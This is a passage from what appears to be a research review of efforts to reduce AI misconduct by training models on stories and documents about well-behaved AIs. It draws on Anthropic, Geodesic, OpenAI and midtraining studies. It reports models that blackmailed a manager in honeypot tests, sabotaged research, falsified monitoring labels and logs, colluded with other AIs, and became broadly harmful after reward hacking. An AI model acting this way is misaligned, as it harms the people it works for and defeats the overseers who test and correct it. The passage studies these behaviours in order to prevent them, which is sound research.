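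Their results are consistent with the density hypothesis but don't test it. The experimenters had no richly plotted stories for comparison, and every sabotage dataset contained 6,000 stories in total, so the number of sabotage stories and their share of the data rose together. The evidence on dilution is mixed. Pretraining-like text weakened transfer in the base model, but *Story Imprinting* also reports that simple triggered behaviours survived when the experimenters mixed the stories with UltraChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations.

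An experiment could separate these possibilities by training models on long and short versions of the stories, once with equal numbers of stories and once with equal amounts of text. A large group of readers could read the same two versions and later encounter someone rude. If the plot strengthened the effect on readers but weakened it on models, absorption would be a poor guide to which stories change an assistant. If it strengthened both, plot would affect models in a way that none of the three explanations predicts.

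## Training on stories about well-behaved AIs

If a model picks up the habits of characters in its training text, its developer can train it on stories about characters who behave well. Anthropic has used this approach, alongside others, since Claude Opus 4.5. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments behind it.

The work began after Claude Opus 4 failed the test that tempts an AI to blackmail a manager over an affair. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version for the public, reports that the model chose blackmail up to 96% of the time.

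### Falling back on fiction

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. The rewards in Claude's safety training might have accidentally encouraged the behaviour, training on other skills might have had a harmful side effect, or safety training might not have covered such situations, so that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They now think the third explanation is largely right. Nearly all of the safety examples Anthropic used to train the Claude 4 models were ordinary chats, whereas the blackmail test puts the model in charge of an email account. They think the model treats the test as the opening of a dramatic story and does what it predicts an AI in such a story would do. It most likely learned to make those predictions from science fiction, they think.

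The team gave Claude Sonnet 4 a scenario that tempts an AI to sabotage cancer research, and varied the AI's name in the scenario. The model misbehaved much more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, although it still misbehaved quite often as Claude. So some of the model's good behaviour depended on its playing Claude.

This result doesn't show what the model bases its behavior on when it plays another character. Given an unfamiliar name, it might act like an AI from a novel or an ambitious employee, or it might assume that the situation is invented and nobody will get hurt. Comparing its behavior under the names of notorious fictional AIs, kindly fictional AIs and dull office software would help to separate these possibilities.

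Anthropic also ran a scaled-down version of its post-training on a small Haiku-class model. Misconduct fell slightly and then levelled off, as one would expect if the training neither caused the misconduct nor did much to correct it. In another experiment, Anthropic added descriptions of software tools to its safety exercises. Misconduct on the tests fell faster even though the tools were no use for the tasks, which also suggests that the original exercises were too narrow.

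However, the small run used mainly alignment data, so it can't rule out a side effect of training on coding or other skills. The models in the document experiments below provide better evidence on that point. Before any reinforcement learning, and without the special documents, they blackmailed the manager more than 60% of the time. They had learned to chat from transcripts from a production model's reinforcement learning, so that stage still had some indirect influence on them.

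### Writing the stories and training on them

For the first experiment, a base model wrote the stories. Its prompt began with the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave, now known as Claude's constitution. Next came a made-up introduction, according to which Claude had studied the document deeply, Anthropic had asked it for stories about superintelligent AI, and the AI in the next story embodied the document well. The prompt ended with a title. This setup made a story about an admirable AI the most natural continuation.

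The resulting stories were clearly fiction, and the prompt contained no request for blackmail or any of the other temptations in the tests. If training on these stories improves a model's test results, the model can't simply have memorised the right response.

A later set of about 12,000 stories was meant more specifically to show an AI with what the team calls good "mental health", because models learn about character largely from text about people. The AI in these stories sets boundaries, handles self-criticism and stays calm in difficult conversations, while the narrator describes the AI's thoughts and how it deals with its emotions. Many of the stories are only about a trying conversation with a user. The stories total 30 million tokens and average about 2,500 each, several times the length of a typical *Story Imprinting* story.

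Each time, a base model trained first on the documents as plain text, then on a small, general set of chat transcripts that taught it to answer users. The comparison model trained only on the transcripts. All the base models predated Anthropic's publication of the blackmail scenario, so their pretraining data could not have included it.

The team used documents instead of chats because models recalled the constitution's contents less well, and made up more, when they trained on documents about it rewritten as questions and answers. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that models usually learn facts from documents, while chats mainly teach them how an assistant talks. A model trained on unfamiliar claims in the Assistant's voice may learn that the Assistant makes things up.

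### How much of the improvement comes from the stories

The tests are honeypots, scenarios that offer a model an easy way to do something wrong. They cover blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The results have different baselines, so the percentages can't be compared directly.

| Training documents | Baseline | Result | Does it isolate stories? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories only, 14 million tokens | No documents | Significantly less misconduct on the honeypots | Yes, but without a control for training on stories in general |
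| About 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) added to other documents | The other documents alone | Misconduct 1.3 to 3 times lower | Mostly, but the total amount of text also grew |
| Constitutional documents together with stories | No documents | Blackmail fell from 65% to 19% | No |
| Over 300 million tokens of varied documents, including some stories | No documents | Blackmail fell from over 60% to 25% | No |
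| Constitutional documents, followed by reinforcement learning | No documents, same reinforcement learning | The lead persisted | No |

The first comparison is the cleanest, but it lacks a control with neutral stories, which mattered in *Story Imprinting*. A matching control would train a model on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that never face a moral choice. These stories might not improve behavior, since neutral stories had little effect on how often models sabotaged users. But without this control, it is unclear whether some of the improvement came from training on fiction about AIs in general rather than from the AIs' good conduct.

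The reduction in the second comparison could mean that a misconduct rate of 30% fell to 23% or to 10%. Blackmail also kept declining as the experimenters enlarged the document collection to 350 million tokens. Another 30 million tokens about the constitution might therefore have helped, and the extra benefit of choosing stories could be smaller than it appears from these figures.

The fall from 65% to 19% is the most striking result but the least informative about the effect of stories, because the constitutional documents changed at the same time. The perfect scores of recent Claude models aren't evidence for the effect of stories either, because Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 directly on scenarios resembling the tests, and Opus 4.5 and later models had several improvements at once.

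To see whether the benefits would last, the team applied reinforcement learning to four versions of a Haiku-class model. One had trained only on general transcripts. The other three had first trained on constitutional documents, and two of these had also trained on better chat examples. The versions that started out better behaved stayed better behaved throughout. The report's introduction credits stories as well as constitutional documents for this, but no version had trained on stories alone.

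The reinforcement learning also used only harm-avoidance exercises, chosen as the most likely to reduce misconduct. Rewarding a model for finishing difficult tasks would be more likely to shrink the lead. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effects of similar documents tended to disappear during reasoning training.

### The case for narrating motives

A good deed can have many motives. If an AI in a story finds the compromising emails and does nothing with them, it may respect the manager's privacy, or it may be afraid of getting caught. Under the Persona Selection Model, this deed alone hardly favours one character over the other, since both would act the same way until nobody was watching. A narrator can make the motive clear by reporting what the AI was thinking, which is Kutasov and colleagues' main argument for using fiction.

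Experiments support the importance of reasons, but they used chats rather than stories. The researchers first collected about 10,000 transcripts in which the Assistant faced temptations much like those in the tests and didn't give in. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on these lowered its average misconduct only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then had the model write new answers under an extra instruction, such as to think carefully about its role and be open about its uncertainty, and removed the instruction before training. In the new answers, the Assistant still refused but spent more of the answer on ethical reasons. Training on the answers produced with the best instruction lowered misconduct to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much data lowered it to about 1%.

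A very different dataset did as well with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. In these "difficult advice" chats, the user faces the dilemma and the Assistant only gives advice. For example, a security engineer at a power grid asks how much an automated system should be able to do without human approval. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. The rewriting was crucial, since misconduct was 19% without it. The model trained on this advice also did better on a broader automated assessment than models trained on near copies of the tests.

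These results make it plausible that narrating a character's motives helps, but the evidence is indirect because it comes from chats. In the chats, the Assistant explains its own decisions to a user, whereas in a story a narrator reports another AI's private thoughts. The improved answers may also have been better in ways unrelated to giving reasons.

Two earlier findings make the step a little easier to accept. The spreadsheet experiment in *Story Imprinting* showed that models can learn from what a narrator only implies about someone's inner state, and Wu and colleagues found that training on another person's thoughts had most of the effect of training on the model's own replies. But the sabotage stories described nobody's thoughts and the habit still spread, so narrated motives aren't necessary for a habit to transfer. They might determine how far it extends, for instance whether an AI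 that refuses to blackmail a manager also refuses to falsify a safety report.

The two-step method of writing stories would let researchers directly test whether including the AI's reasons matters, by keeping the dialogue and events the same in every story and giving the reasons in only half of them. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure which features of the stories matter. They believe the attention to psychological health was important, but acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well.

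In the paper's appendix, training on highly ethical answers reduced misconduct more when an instruction to be ruthless came before the answers. The inoculation account predicts this, because a prompt that makes misconduct more likely leaves more of it for training to correct. By the same logic, a story that makes betrayal seem likely until the AI declines should have more effect than one in which nothing tempts the AI.

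### A controlled test on open models

Anthropic's experiments are hard for outsiders to check because they used its own models and data. The closest controlled test on open models is *Model Spec Midtraining*, in which Li and colleagues trained models on documents explaining a model spec, and then on example dialogues that followed it. A model spec is a developer's written account of how its model should behave, much like Claude's constitution. The experiment tested whether the documents would change what the models learned from the dialogues.

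One experiment used a preference for cream cheese. Some documents linked it to a concern for affordability, and others linked it to a fondness for America. The dialogues showed only the preference, which fits either motive. If the documents work as intended, a model trained on the affordability documents should favour affordable things, and a model trained on the America documents should favour American things, even though both trained on identical dialogues.

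Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated this with six open models. They pointed out that documents praising America may make a model more pro-American whatever dialogues follow. To isolate the combined effect, they measured a trait T with and without each kind of training and calculated

T(both) − T(dialogues only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

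Suppose a model favours affordable options 20% of the time with neither kind of training, 30% after the documents, 40% after the dialogues and 70% after both. The documents alone add 10 points and the dialogues alone add 20, so adding the two effects would predict 50%. The formula gives 70 − 40 − 30 + 20, so 20 points come from the combination. Across six models and two motives, Baines and colleagues found that this extra effect was clearly positive in six of the twelve cases, marginal in one and indistinguishable from zero in five. The largest was about 20 points.

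The method did better on scenarios like Anthropic's honeypots. The table gives the misconduct rates that Li and colleagues reported and those that Baines and colleagues measured when they retested the same trained models.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, reported | Qwen2.5-32B, retested | Qwen3-32B, reported | Qwen3-32B, retested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| Dialogues only | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
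| Documents, then dialogues | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

For Qwen2.5, the documents made a large difference, and a new training run by Baines and colleagues gave nearly the same result (6% with the documents and 44% without). For Qwen3, the dialogues had already produced most of the effect.

None of this tests stories. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* followed the same approach with Gemini 3 Flash, using documents such as Reddit threads, blog posts, emails and research papers. These documents describe a world in which the model has certain traits and explain why, but they aren't narratives with a plot and a narrator. The open-model results therefore support explaining a model's motives in documents, whatever form the explanation takes.

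The Google DeepMind team's difficulties suggest lessons for anyone writing stories instead. In many of its early documents, somebody criticises Gemini and then realises that Gemini was right. The team thinks these documents sent a confusing signal and removed them. It also warns that if every text calls for a virtue, the model may learn to show it all the time. One version was trained on chat examples of asking for clarification, each reasonable by itself, and learned to ask for clarification even of "What is 1+1?". Stories in which an AI agonises over every request could presumably do similar damage.

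Another experiment by Baines and colleagues gives a reason to prefer stories to essays. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign ships' crews according to a charter of seven rules, and wrote documents about it. The later dialogues demonstrated only five of the rules. Training on the documents raised a large model's rate of following the other two from 19% to 53%, and a smaller model's from 26% to 37%. When they replaced worked examples of those two rules with general descriptions, the gains shrank in both models. Stories have to show somebody doing something, so they are worked examples.

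The same experiments also show how easily later training can undo the documents' effect. One model was trained on documents about the charter, then on dialogues that fitted both the charter and a rival motive, making as much money as possible. When the two conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. Changing 2% of the dialogues to favour profit reduced this to 13%, though the model still described the charter accurately and claimed to value rules over profit about as often as before. In the repeat of Li and colleagues' work, including 2% hostile dialogues raised Qwen2.5's misconduct rate from 6% to 31%, still well below the 65% it reached without the documents.

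### What Claude thinks and what the model thinks

After training on constitutional documents, a model gave different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?". Kutasov and colleagues think this means the model hasn't fully taken on the character of Claude. The difference remained when they added high-quality chat examples, and they also found it in Claude Opus 4.5. So a model might learn a lot about an admirable AI from third-person text without coming to speak as that AI.

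Among the team's experimental models, those that recalled the constitution best also gave better answers to open questions about values and blackmailed less, which suggests that they hadn't merely memorised it. But models trained on more documents would tend to do better on all three measures, so the correlation doesn't show that knowing the constitution produces good conduct. Google DeepMind's early models could list the desired traits without reliably showing them in conversation.

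A stronger reply is that the honeypots measure what a model does, and behavior improved despite the gap in self-description. The name test could provide further evidence. If models misbehave under other names because they don't predict good behavior from AIs in general, then stories about AIs in general should help most when the AI in the scenario isn't called Claude. If the stories helped only under the name Claude, that would count against this explanation.

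### Problems the honeypots may miss

Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that three kinds of contrived scenario can't represent everything an AI might do wrong. Two months after their report, Anthropic published four case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels meant for monitoring AIs, and coached whistleblowers. Anthropic was looking for such behaviour in simulations, and the models it tested included Claude models. Even a perfect score on the older tests evidently leaves a lot unexamined, though the cases don't show that story training failed.

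Kutasov and colleagues also don't claim that their methods would keep a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to keep such training from making a model more broadly harmful. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws, hoping that a model with this view wouldn't come to see itself as bad when it cheated. The model adopted the view and defended it when challenged. But when reinforcement learning then rewarded it for cheating on programming tasks, it became more broadly harmful than models that hadn't been trained on the documents. Its average misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

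A second set of documents, which linked reward hacking to particular ethical positions, did steer the model as intended. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a new association more reliably than they can override an old one. This matters because stories about good AIs may have to override associations from many older stories about bad ones. Their documents weren't mainly fiction, though, and were meant to make a form of misconduct seem acceptable, whereas Anthropic's stories show good conduct.

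Another worry is that a model might one day resent having been shaped by invented stories. A contributor to the forum discussion *Alignment pretraining could backfire* replied that a model with a good start is less likely to resent it than a neutral model is to resent later training. The contributor also saw no need to deceive the model, and suggested telling it that the stories are synthetic and what they are for. Labels of this kind have had little effect in other experiments, so telling the model would probably not weaken the training much.

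### Did science fiction cause the blackmail?

Anthropic claimed more when publicising the research than the experiments had shown. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes the company as tracing the behaviour mainly to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The Next Web put this claim in a headline, *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026).

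The forum post *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* argues that the research doesn't establish hyperstition, which it uses to mean the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps to bring it about. The author accepts that models pick up behaviour from characters in their training text, but denies that the experiments identify evil AIs in particular as the source. The most effective remedy was the difficult advice, not a set of stories.

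In the discussion below the post, the author offers two other explanations that fit the same results. The first is that the model may have been playing the disgruntled employee, since it has read many stories in which one human blackmails another, and the scenario includes an affair and a deadline that a storyteller would be expected to use. The second is that reinforcement learning may have given the model a slight drive for power, and the scenario offered a way to get it. In either case, training on many stories about good AIs could have suppressed the problem even if it had nothing to do with the problem's origin.

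A commenter replied that a fix needn't resemble the cause, so chat examples could be the best fix for a problem that began in pretraining. The commenter also argued that the success of positive stories shows that a model's expectations about AIs affect its behavior even after chat training, which makes the science-fiction explanation plausible, though not proven.

Of the author's two explanations, the one based on reinforcement learning is weaker, because the experimental models blackmailed so often before they had any reinforcement learning. The disgruntled employee explanation is harder to dismiss, because training on stories about humans is enough to change how an assistant behaves. The name test also fits this explanation, since a model that isn't playing Claude may more readily play an employee. Anthropic's evidence therefore suggests that the behaviour comes mainly from pretraining,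 but it doesn't single out one kind of pretraining text.

Stories about people could help narrow this down. One model would train on stories about AIs that face replacement and behave well, and another on stories about employees who face dismissal and behave equally well. If both sets reduced blackmail by the same amount, there would be little reason to single out fiction about AIs. This comparison would test ways to reduce blackmail, but not what causes it. Testing the cause requires removing the suspect text from pretraining. A co-author of *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reported in the same discussion that removing almost all text about AI improved a small model only modestly, and much less than adding positive text did.

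## Trials in which stories helped little

*Alignment Pretraining* tested whether training text about AI changes the choices a model makes. Removing such text helped somewhat, and adding documents about well-behaved AIs cut the share of bad choices from 45% to 9%. Using fiction about well-behaved AIs instead gave much worse results. A team at OpenAI later trained a more capable model on some of the documents that had worked and found no reliable benefit in realistic chats or tasks.

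### Documents written to match the questions

The researchers, led by the AI safety group Geodesic Research, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. The four main models differed only in their training text about AI. The team trained one on ordinary web text. For another, they removed documents that contained terms such as "HAL 9000" or "OpenAI", or that mentioned something like a robot along with a word like "dangerous". The filter excluded about 9% of the documents, including a news report on a public meeting about the ethics of military AI. They trained the last two on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AIs behaving badly in one model's data and well in the other's.

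Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the test, which has 4,174 questions based on essays, podcasts and textbook chapters about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one of them bad but useful to an AI with goals of its own. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to the AI's own.

The team then had several language models write documents based on 2,671 of these questions. For each question, the models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation chooses well, and about as many in which it chooses badly. The documents give the AI's reasons for rejecting the alternative. They include science fiction passages and film plot summaries, but also research papers, news articles and textbook chapters, so the main results don't isolate the effect of the fiction. The other 1,503 questions came from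 a textbook and had no matching documents.

The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. In the last column, the models had also been through post-training, and a system prompt told them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| What the model read about AI | Matched questions | Unmatched questions | Matched questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
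| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Documents about misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The good documents helped about as much on the unmatched questions, so the model hadn't just memorised an answer for each situation. But it didn't have to generalise far, because Claude wrote both sets of questions in the same format and about the same kinds of danger, and all the models had trained on a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions.

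Filtering was much less effective than adding good documents, and its advantage over ordinary text shrank to about six points after post-training. This is possibly because a model trained on almost no text about AIs in dangerous situations learns little about how an AI should behave in them. The good documents often show an AI considering the bad option before rejecting it.

The 21% is the strangest figure in the table because it means that, after post-training, the model that had read about misbehaving AIs chose better than the one that had read only ordinary text. Documents about well-behaved AIs improved on ordinary text by 25 points, compared with 13 for those about misbehaving AIs. Some of the benefit may come simply from reading about AIs in such dilemmas, whichever way the AIs choose. The team suggests that early exposure to bad behaviour could make that behaviour easier to correct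 in post-training.

The post-training consisted of about two million example conversations, followed by training on pairs of better and worse answers, with no reinforcement learning of the kind used for reasoning models. Further finetuning on Python problems and multiple-choice questions barely changed the rates. But finetuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice made every model broadly harmful, including the one trained on text about well-behaved AIs.

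### Huckleberry Finn with an AI companion

In an appendix, the team compared its targeted documents with two collections of fiction from Hyperstition AI, a project that generates stories about good AIs. Each kind of text made up roughly 1% to 2% of the midtraining data for a model otherwise trained on filtered text.

The first collection has 5,219 retellings of older fiction with a kind AI added, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a steadfast AI companion. They average about 169,000 tokens, the length of a substantial novel. Aaron, in *Silicon Morality Plays*, explains that the project borrowed existing plots because language models are bad at ending stories at the right point and lose track of unresolved plot threads. The first 2,000 or so plots came from chatbot summaries of popular works in the public domain, and the rest came from a database of plot summaries. The project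 also added three random storytelling conventions to each novel for variety.

The second collection has 28,872 stories about a virtuous being whose name is a token the model had never seen. They average about 12,000 tokens and take place in many periods and countries. The being follows principles taken from a constitution for AIs, though it often isn't the main character. Aaron had planned to use an obscure symbol as the name, but a reader pointed out that an online subculture was already using it. A new token has no such associations, so whatever the model expects of the being must come from the stories. The researchers could then tell the model that it was one of these beings and see whether it behaved like one. Aaron wrote beforehand that he didn't really expect this to work, but that it was cheap enough to try.

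Both collections did much worse than the targeted documents, which cut bad choices on the matched questions from 31% to 2% in a model trained on filtered text. The team describes its results with stories as negative, with one partial exception. The model trained on stories about virtuous beings chose badly less often than the model trained on ordinary web text when it was told that it was one of those beings. The team takes this as some evidence that training can create expectations about roles other than "AI assistant". But the story model was also trained on filtered text, which lowers the rate by itself, so the comparison doesn't show how much the stories contributed.

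The novels failed even though they came to 881 million tokens, compared with about 500 million for the targeted documents, so a shortage of text can't explain the result. The team offers three other explanations. The targeted documents closely resembled the test, they spent far more of their length on how an AI behaves, and a model with 6.9 billion parameters may be too small to apply lessons from gentle stories to dangerous situations. The tests in the appendix used only base models, so the stories might also have made more difference after post-training.

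### OpenAI's attempt with a reasoning model

OpenAI tested Geodesic's documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model that the company released in 2025. One copy trained on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AIs (about 340 million tokens). One of those documents is a pitch for a film in which an AI called Astra checks another AI's code and has to choose between deception and honesty. A second copy trained on the same number of documents about misbehaving AIs, and a third trained on none of the documents.

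All three then learned to reason, first from examples and then through reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other problems. The team left out safety training because it might have hidden or exaggerated the documents' effect.

Of the three models, the one trained on documents about well-behaved AIs did best on Geodesic's multiple-choice questions and the one trained on documents about misbehaving AIs did worst, as expected. But the differences were smaller than in Geodesic's models, and smaller still on the unmatched questions. All three also scored much better than Geodesic's models had, which left less room for improvement. OpenAI reports that the harm from the documents about misbehaving AIs tended to disappear during reasoning training.

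The seven chat tests were less like the training documents. One used real, anonymised ChatGPT conversations that tended to provoke deceptive replies. Others measured compliance with OpenAI's own rules, willingness to remove safety oversight, and blackmail. On five of the seven, models trained on documents about good AIs scored about the same as models trained on documents about bad AIs. The first group behaved better in the blackmail scenario, but the second scored higher on a benchmark of concern for people's long-term well-being.

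In the last group of tests, the three models did tasks in which they could secretly break rules or cheat on impossible programming problems. Their average scores didn't differ significantly. The model trained on good documents did best on tests for colluding with other AIs and falsifying logs, and worst on a test that involved checking a long document.

On every chat test, both sets of documents did at least as well as no documents. OpenAI suggests that reading about misconduct of either kind makes the subject more prominent to the model, which may then learn good behaviour more efficiently during reinforcement learning. Geodesic's surprising 21% fits this explanation, although its models were not trained with reinforcement learning. OpenAI also mentions the less welcome possibility that such documents make a model better at noticing when it is being tested.

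These results suggest another control that Anthropic's experiments with stories lacked, which is training a model on equally well-written stories about AIs that give in to temptation. If those stories reduced misconduct as much as stories about admirable AIs did, the AIs' good example would not explain the reduction.

The two companies' results are also more similar than they seem. Training on text about good AIs clearly helped OpenAI's model on only one chat test, an adapted version of Anthropic's blackmail scenario.

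### Early or late in training

Geodesic also varied when it trained its models on the documents. Some models got them throughout training, some only during midtraining (the last 9% of training), and some in an extra stage at the end that added one billion tokens, half of them from the documents. The table gives the rates of bad choices on the matched questions. The post-trained models had the same system prompt as before.

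| When the model read the documents | Good documents, base model | Good documents, after post-training | Bad documents, base model | Bad documents, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout (5.5 billion tokens) | 9% | 9% | 51% | 21% |
| Midtraining only (500 million) | 6% | 14% | 67% | 42% |
| Extra final stage only (500 million) | 1% | 9% | 74% | 43% |

Both good and bad documents affected the base models most when they came late in training. After post-training, models that had read good documents only in the final stage of base-model training did about as well as those that had read them throughout, with less than a tenth as much text. A developer could therefore use good documents to improve an existing base model without training a new one. The 21% also depends on timing. When the bad documents came late, the model was worse after post-training than one that had never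 read them.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about timing in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They inserted short comments, averaging 53 tokens, into about 10% of the documents in a pretraining collection. In each comment, an invented speaker, guided by a written constitution, reacts in the first person to the preceding text. One model was trained on the comments from the start and another only at the end, with the same amount of material to learn.

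The early comments worked better on questions about the constitution and on moral dilemmas that the training didn't target. With 3 billion parameters, the model trained on the comments early chose the risky option in the dilemmas 19 points less often than the one trained on them late. With 1.7 billion parameters and less training, the difference was only about 4 points. Late comments worked as well or slightly better for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get harmful answers from a model).

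The two studies may not conflict. Geodesic's test closely resembled its documents, so material the model had read recently could be especially useful there. Values that have to carry over to unfamiliar dilemmas may take longer to learn. On Geodesic's unmatched questions, models that read the documents throughout did slightly better after post-training than models that read them at the end (7% against 9%), but those that read them throughout had also seen far more of them.

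The early comments improved the model's choices in the dilemmas only if post-training used answers written in the same reflective style. The benefit disappeared when post-training used ordinary answers to the same requests. Minder and colleagues call training on the reflective answers "persona binding" because it connects the assistant to the speaker in the pretraining data.

In one variation, a small model trained on comments rewritten in the third person scored about as well on the constitution questions as one trained on no comments. This is discouraging for third-person stories, but the post-training answers were still in the first person, so the comments may have failed because the two styles didn't match. Pairing third-person comments with third-person reflections in post-training would help show whether the mismatch was the cause.

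*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) had a different result from the other two studies. The researchers rewrote harmful web pages to explain the dangers and added examples of refusals to a small model's pretraining data. In ordinary use, the safest models were often those first given this material 20% or 60% of the way through training. Starting at the beginning was best when the researchers used a search method that discards continuations the model itself predicts will be harmful. Models that started earlier also saw more safety material in total, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of timing.

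None of the three studies varied the timing of stories in training. Measuring its effect would require giving models the same stories in equal amounts at the beginning, middle or end of training, and testing them on familiar and unfamiliar situations before and after post-training. Timing is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement between OpenAI and Anthropic, because both added their documents after ordinary pretraining.

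### Too much plot, or the wrong kind of situation?

Kutasov and colleagues reduced misconduct with stories unrelated to their tests. The table compares these stories with the less effective texts.

| | Novels with a kind AI | Stories about the invented being | OpenAI's good documents | Anthropic's stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total tokens | 881 million | 346 million | 340 million | 14 million |
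| Average length in tokens | 169,000 | 12,000 | 1,500 | about 2,500 in a later set |
| Based on the test questions? | No | No | Yes, for the multiple-choice test | No |
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | 6.9 billion parameters | Size of o4-mini | Claude base model, size undisclosed |
| Training before the test | None | None | Reasoning, without safety training | General chats |
| Tests | Two-option questions | Two-option questions | Questions, chats and tasks | Scenarios that tempt the model |
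| Result | Much worse than targeted documents | Much worse than targeted documents | Consistent benefit only on the questions | Significantly less misconduct |

The density hypothesis, which ties transfer to a habit's share of the training text, fits the failure of the novels, since most of *Huckleberry Finn* is still about Huck and Jim's journey down the river rather than the AI's conduct. The absolute amount of relevant text can't be what matters, because even if only a twentieth of the text in the novels concerned the AI's conduct, that would be 44 million tokens, about three times all of Anthropic's 14 million.

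The share of the training stage is a better candidate. If a fraction d of the stories' text concerns the AI's conduct, the stories contain N tokens, and the whole stage contains T tokens, then

share = d × N / T

If 5% of the novels' text is relevant (d = 0.05) and the midtraining stage is 50 billion tokens, their share is about 0.09%. If 80% of the targeted documents' text is relevant, their share is 0.8%, about nine times as high. If half of the text in Anthropic's stories is relevant and the model was trained on little else during that stage, their share is close to 50%. The values of d are guesses, but the shares differ so much that better estimates probably wouldn't change their order.

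Geodesic's results on timing are consistent with this. The model made bad choices 6% of the time when 500 million tokens of good documents were spread through midtraining, and 1% of the time when the same documents made up half of a short final stage. The short stage also came later, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of concentration and timing. Nobody has tested the novels or the stories about the invented being in this way. They made up only a small part of midtraining, and might have worked better as most of a short final stage.

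The other obvious explanation is that the fiction was too unlike the test. Geodesic's successful documents put an AI in the same situations as the questions, whereas the fiction mostly showed good behaviour when little was at stake. OpenAI's results also support this explanation, since the benefit was clearest on the questions that had inspired the documents. Anthropic's stories are the main evidence against it, although stories about superintelligent AI may still be closer in theme to the tests than a retold classic is.

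Density and distance changed together in Geodesic's appendix, because the texts with the most plot were also the least like the test. Separating them takes four sets of texts with the same total length. Two would put an AI in the test situations, one through short accounts and the other through long stories with a full plot. The other two would show everyday kindness in the same two forms. If density matters, both short sets should help more than the long ones. If distance matters, both sets about the test situations should help more than the sets about everyday kindness. The Geodesic team itself asks for part of this comparison, using data about the invented being that is generated from the same source as the team's targeted documents.

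### Model size

Geodesic's model may have been too small to learn from a story how to behave in a crisis, and some evidence supports this. Baines and colleagues found that documents about their invented charter had no effect on a model with 4 billion parameters at any dose they tried, up to 50 million tokens, but did affect models with 12 billion or more. Minder and colleagues found that the advantage of early comments grew as they increased the model's size and the amount of training together.

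Training on such documents doesn't reliably work better in larger models. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, used documents to teach models that harmful behaviour belongs to one specially marked context. They then trained the models to give risky advice in that context, hoping the harmful behaviour would stay there. This worked fairly well in a model with 120 billion parameters, but not reliably in models from the same family with 30 billion or 550 billion. O'Brien and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to sensitivity to training settings. OpenAI's model was also far more capable than Geodesic's, yet what it learned from the documents transferred little to realistic tasks.

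To test fairly whether model size matters, researchers would need to train several models from one family on the same stories, using the best learning rate for each. Otherwise, a large model could look unresponsive just because its learning rate was wrong. Running this test with Hyperstition AI's two story collections would show whether they failed because of the model or the stories.

### What the model learns afterwards

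The type of post-training is a more plausible explanation for the disagreement between OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI trained its models with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and included no safety training. In Anthropic's test of stories alone, the model learned only to chat during post-training. Anthropic's later reinforcement learning rewarded avoiding harm, so it encouraged the same behavior as the documents.

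The best controlled evidence comes from Baines and colleagues, who also varied the kind of later training in their experiments with the ships' charter. The training tasks were again consistent with both following the charter and preferring the cheapest crew. After supervised finetuning, a model that had read about the charter followed it 34 points more often than a model that hadn't. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points, and both models usually chose the cheapest crew. When a model could reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheapest crew.

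Even supervised finetuning can weaken what a model has read. The same team wrote documents about an imaginary programming language, Python 4, with eight unusual rules. They then finetuned models on examples of four of the rules, and the models became less likely to follow the other four. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a small Llama model on about 3,000 documents that linked helpful AI with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a test of moral reasoning about animals, compared with 40% for a model trained on similar questions and answers. After 5,000 examples of unrelated instructions, the advantage was gone. (The documents also contained about 27 times as much text to learn from, so the original comparison wasn't equal.)

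On the other hand, Li and colleagues got their large reductions in misconduct when the dialogues that followed the documents taught the same values. To test whether later training explains the disagreement, researchers could start with OpenAI's three models just after training on the documents. They would give separate copies a short course of general chats, training to avoid harm, or OpenAI's reasoning training, then run Anthropic's tests on all of them. If the good documents helped after the first two but not the third, the reasoning training would be responsible. If they never helped, the documents would be the more likely problem.

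### Choosing an answer and carrying out a task

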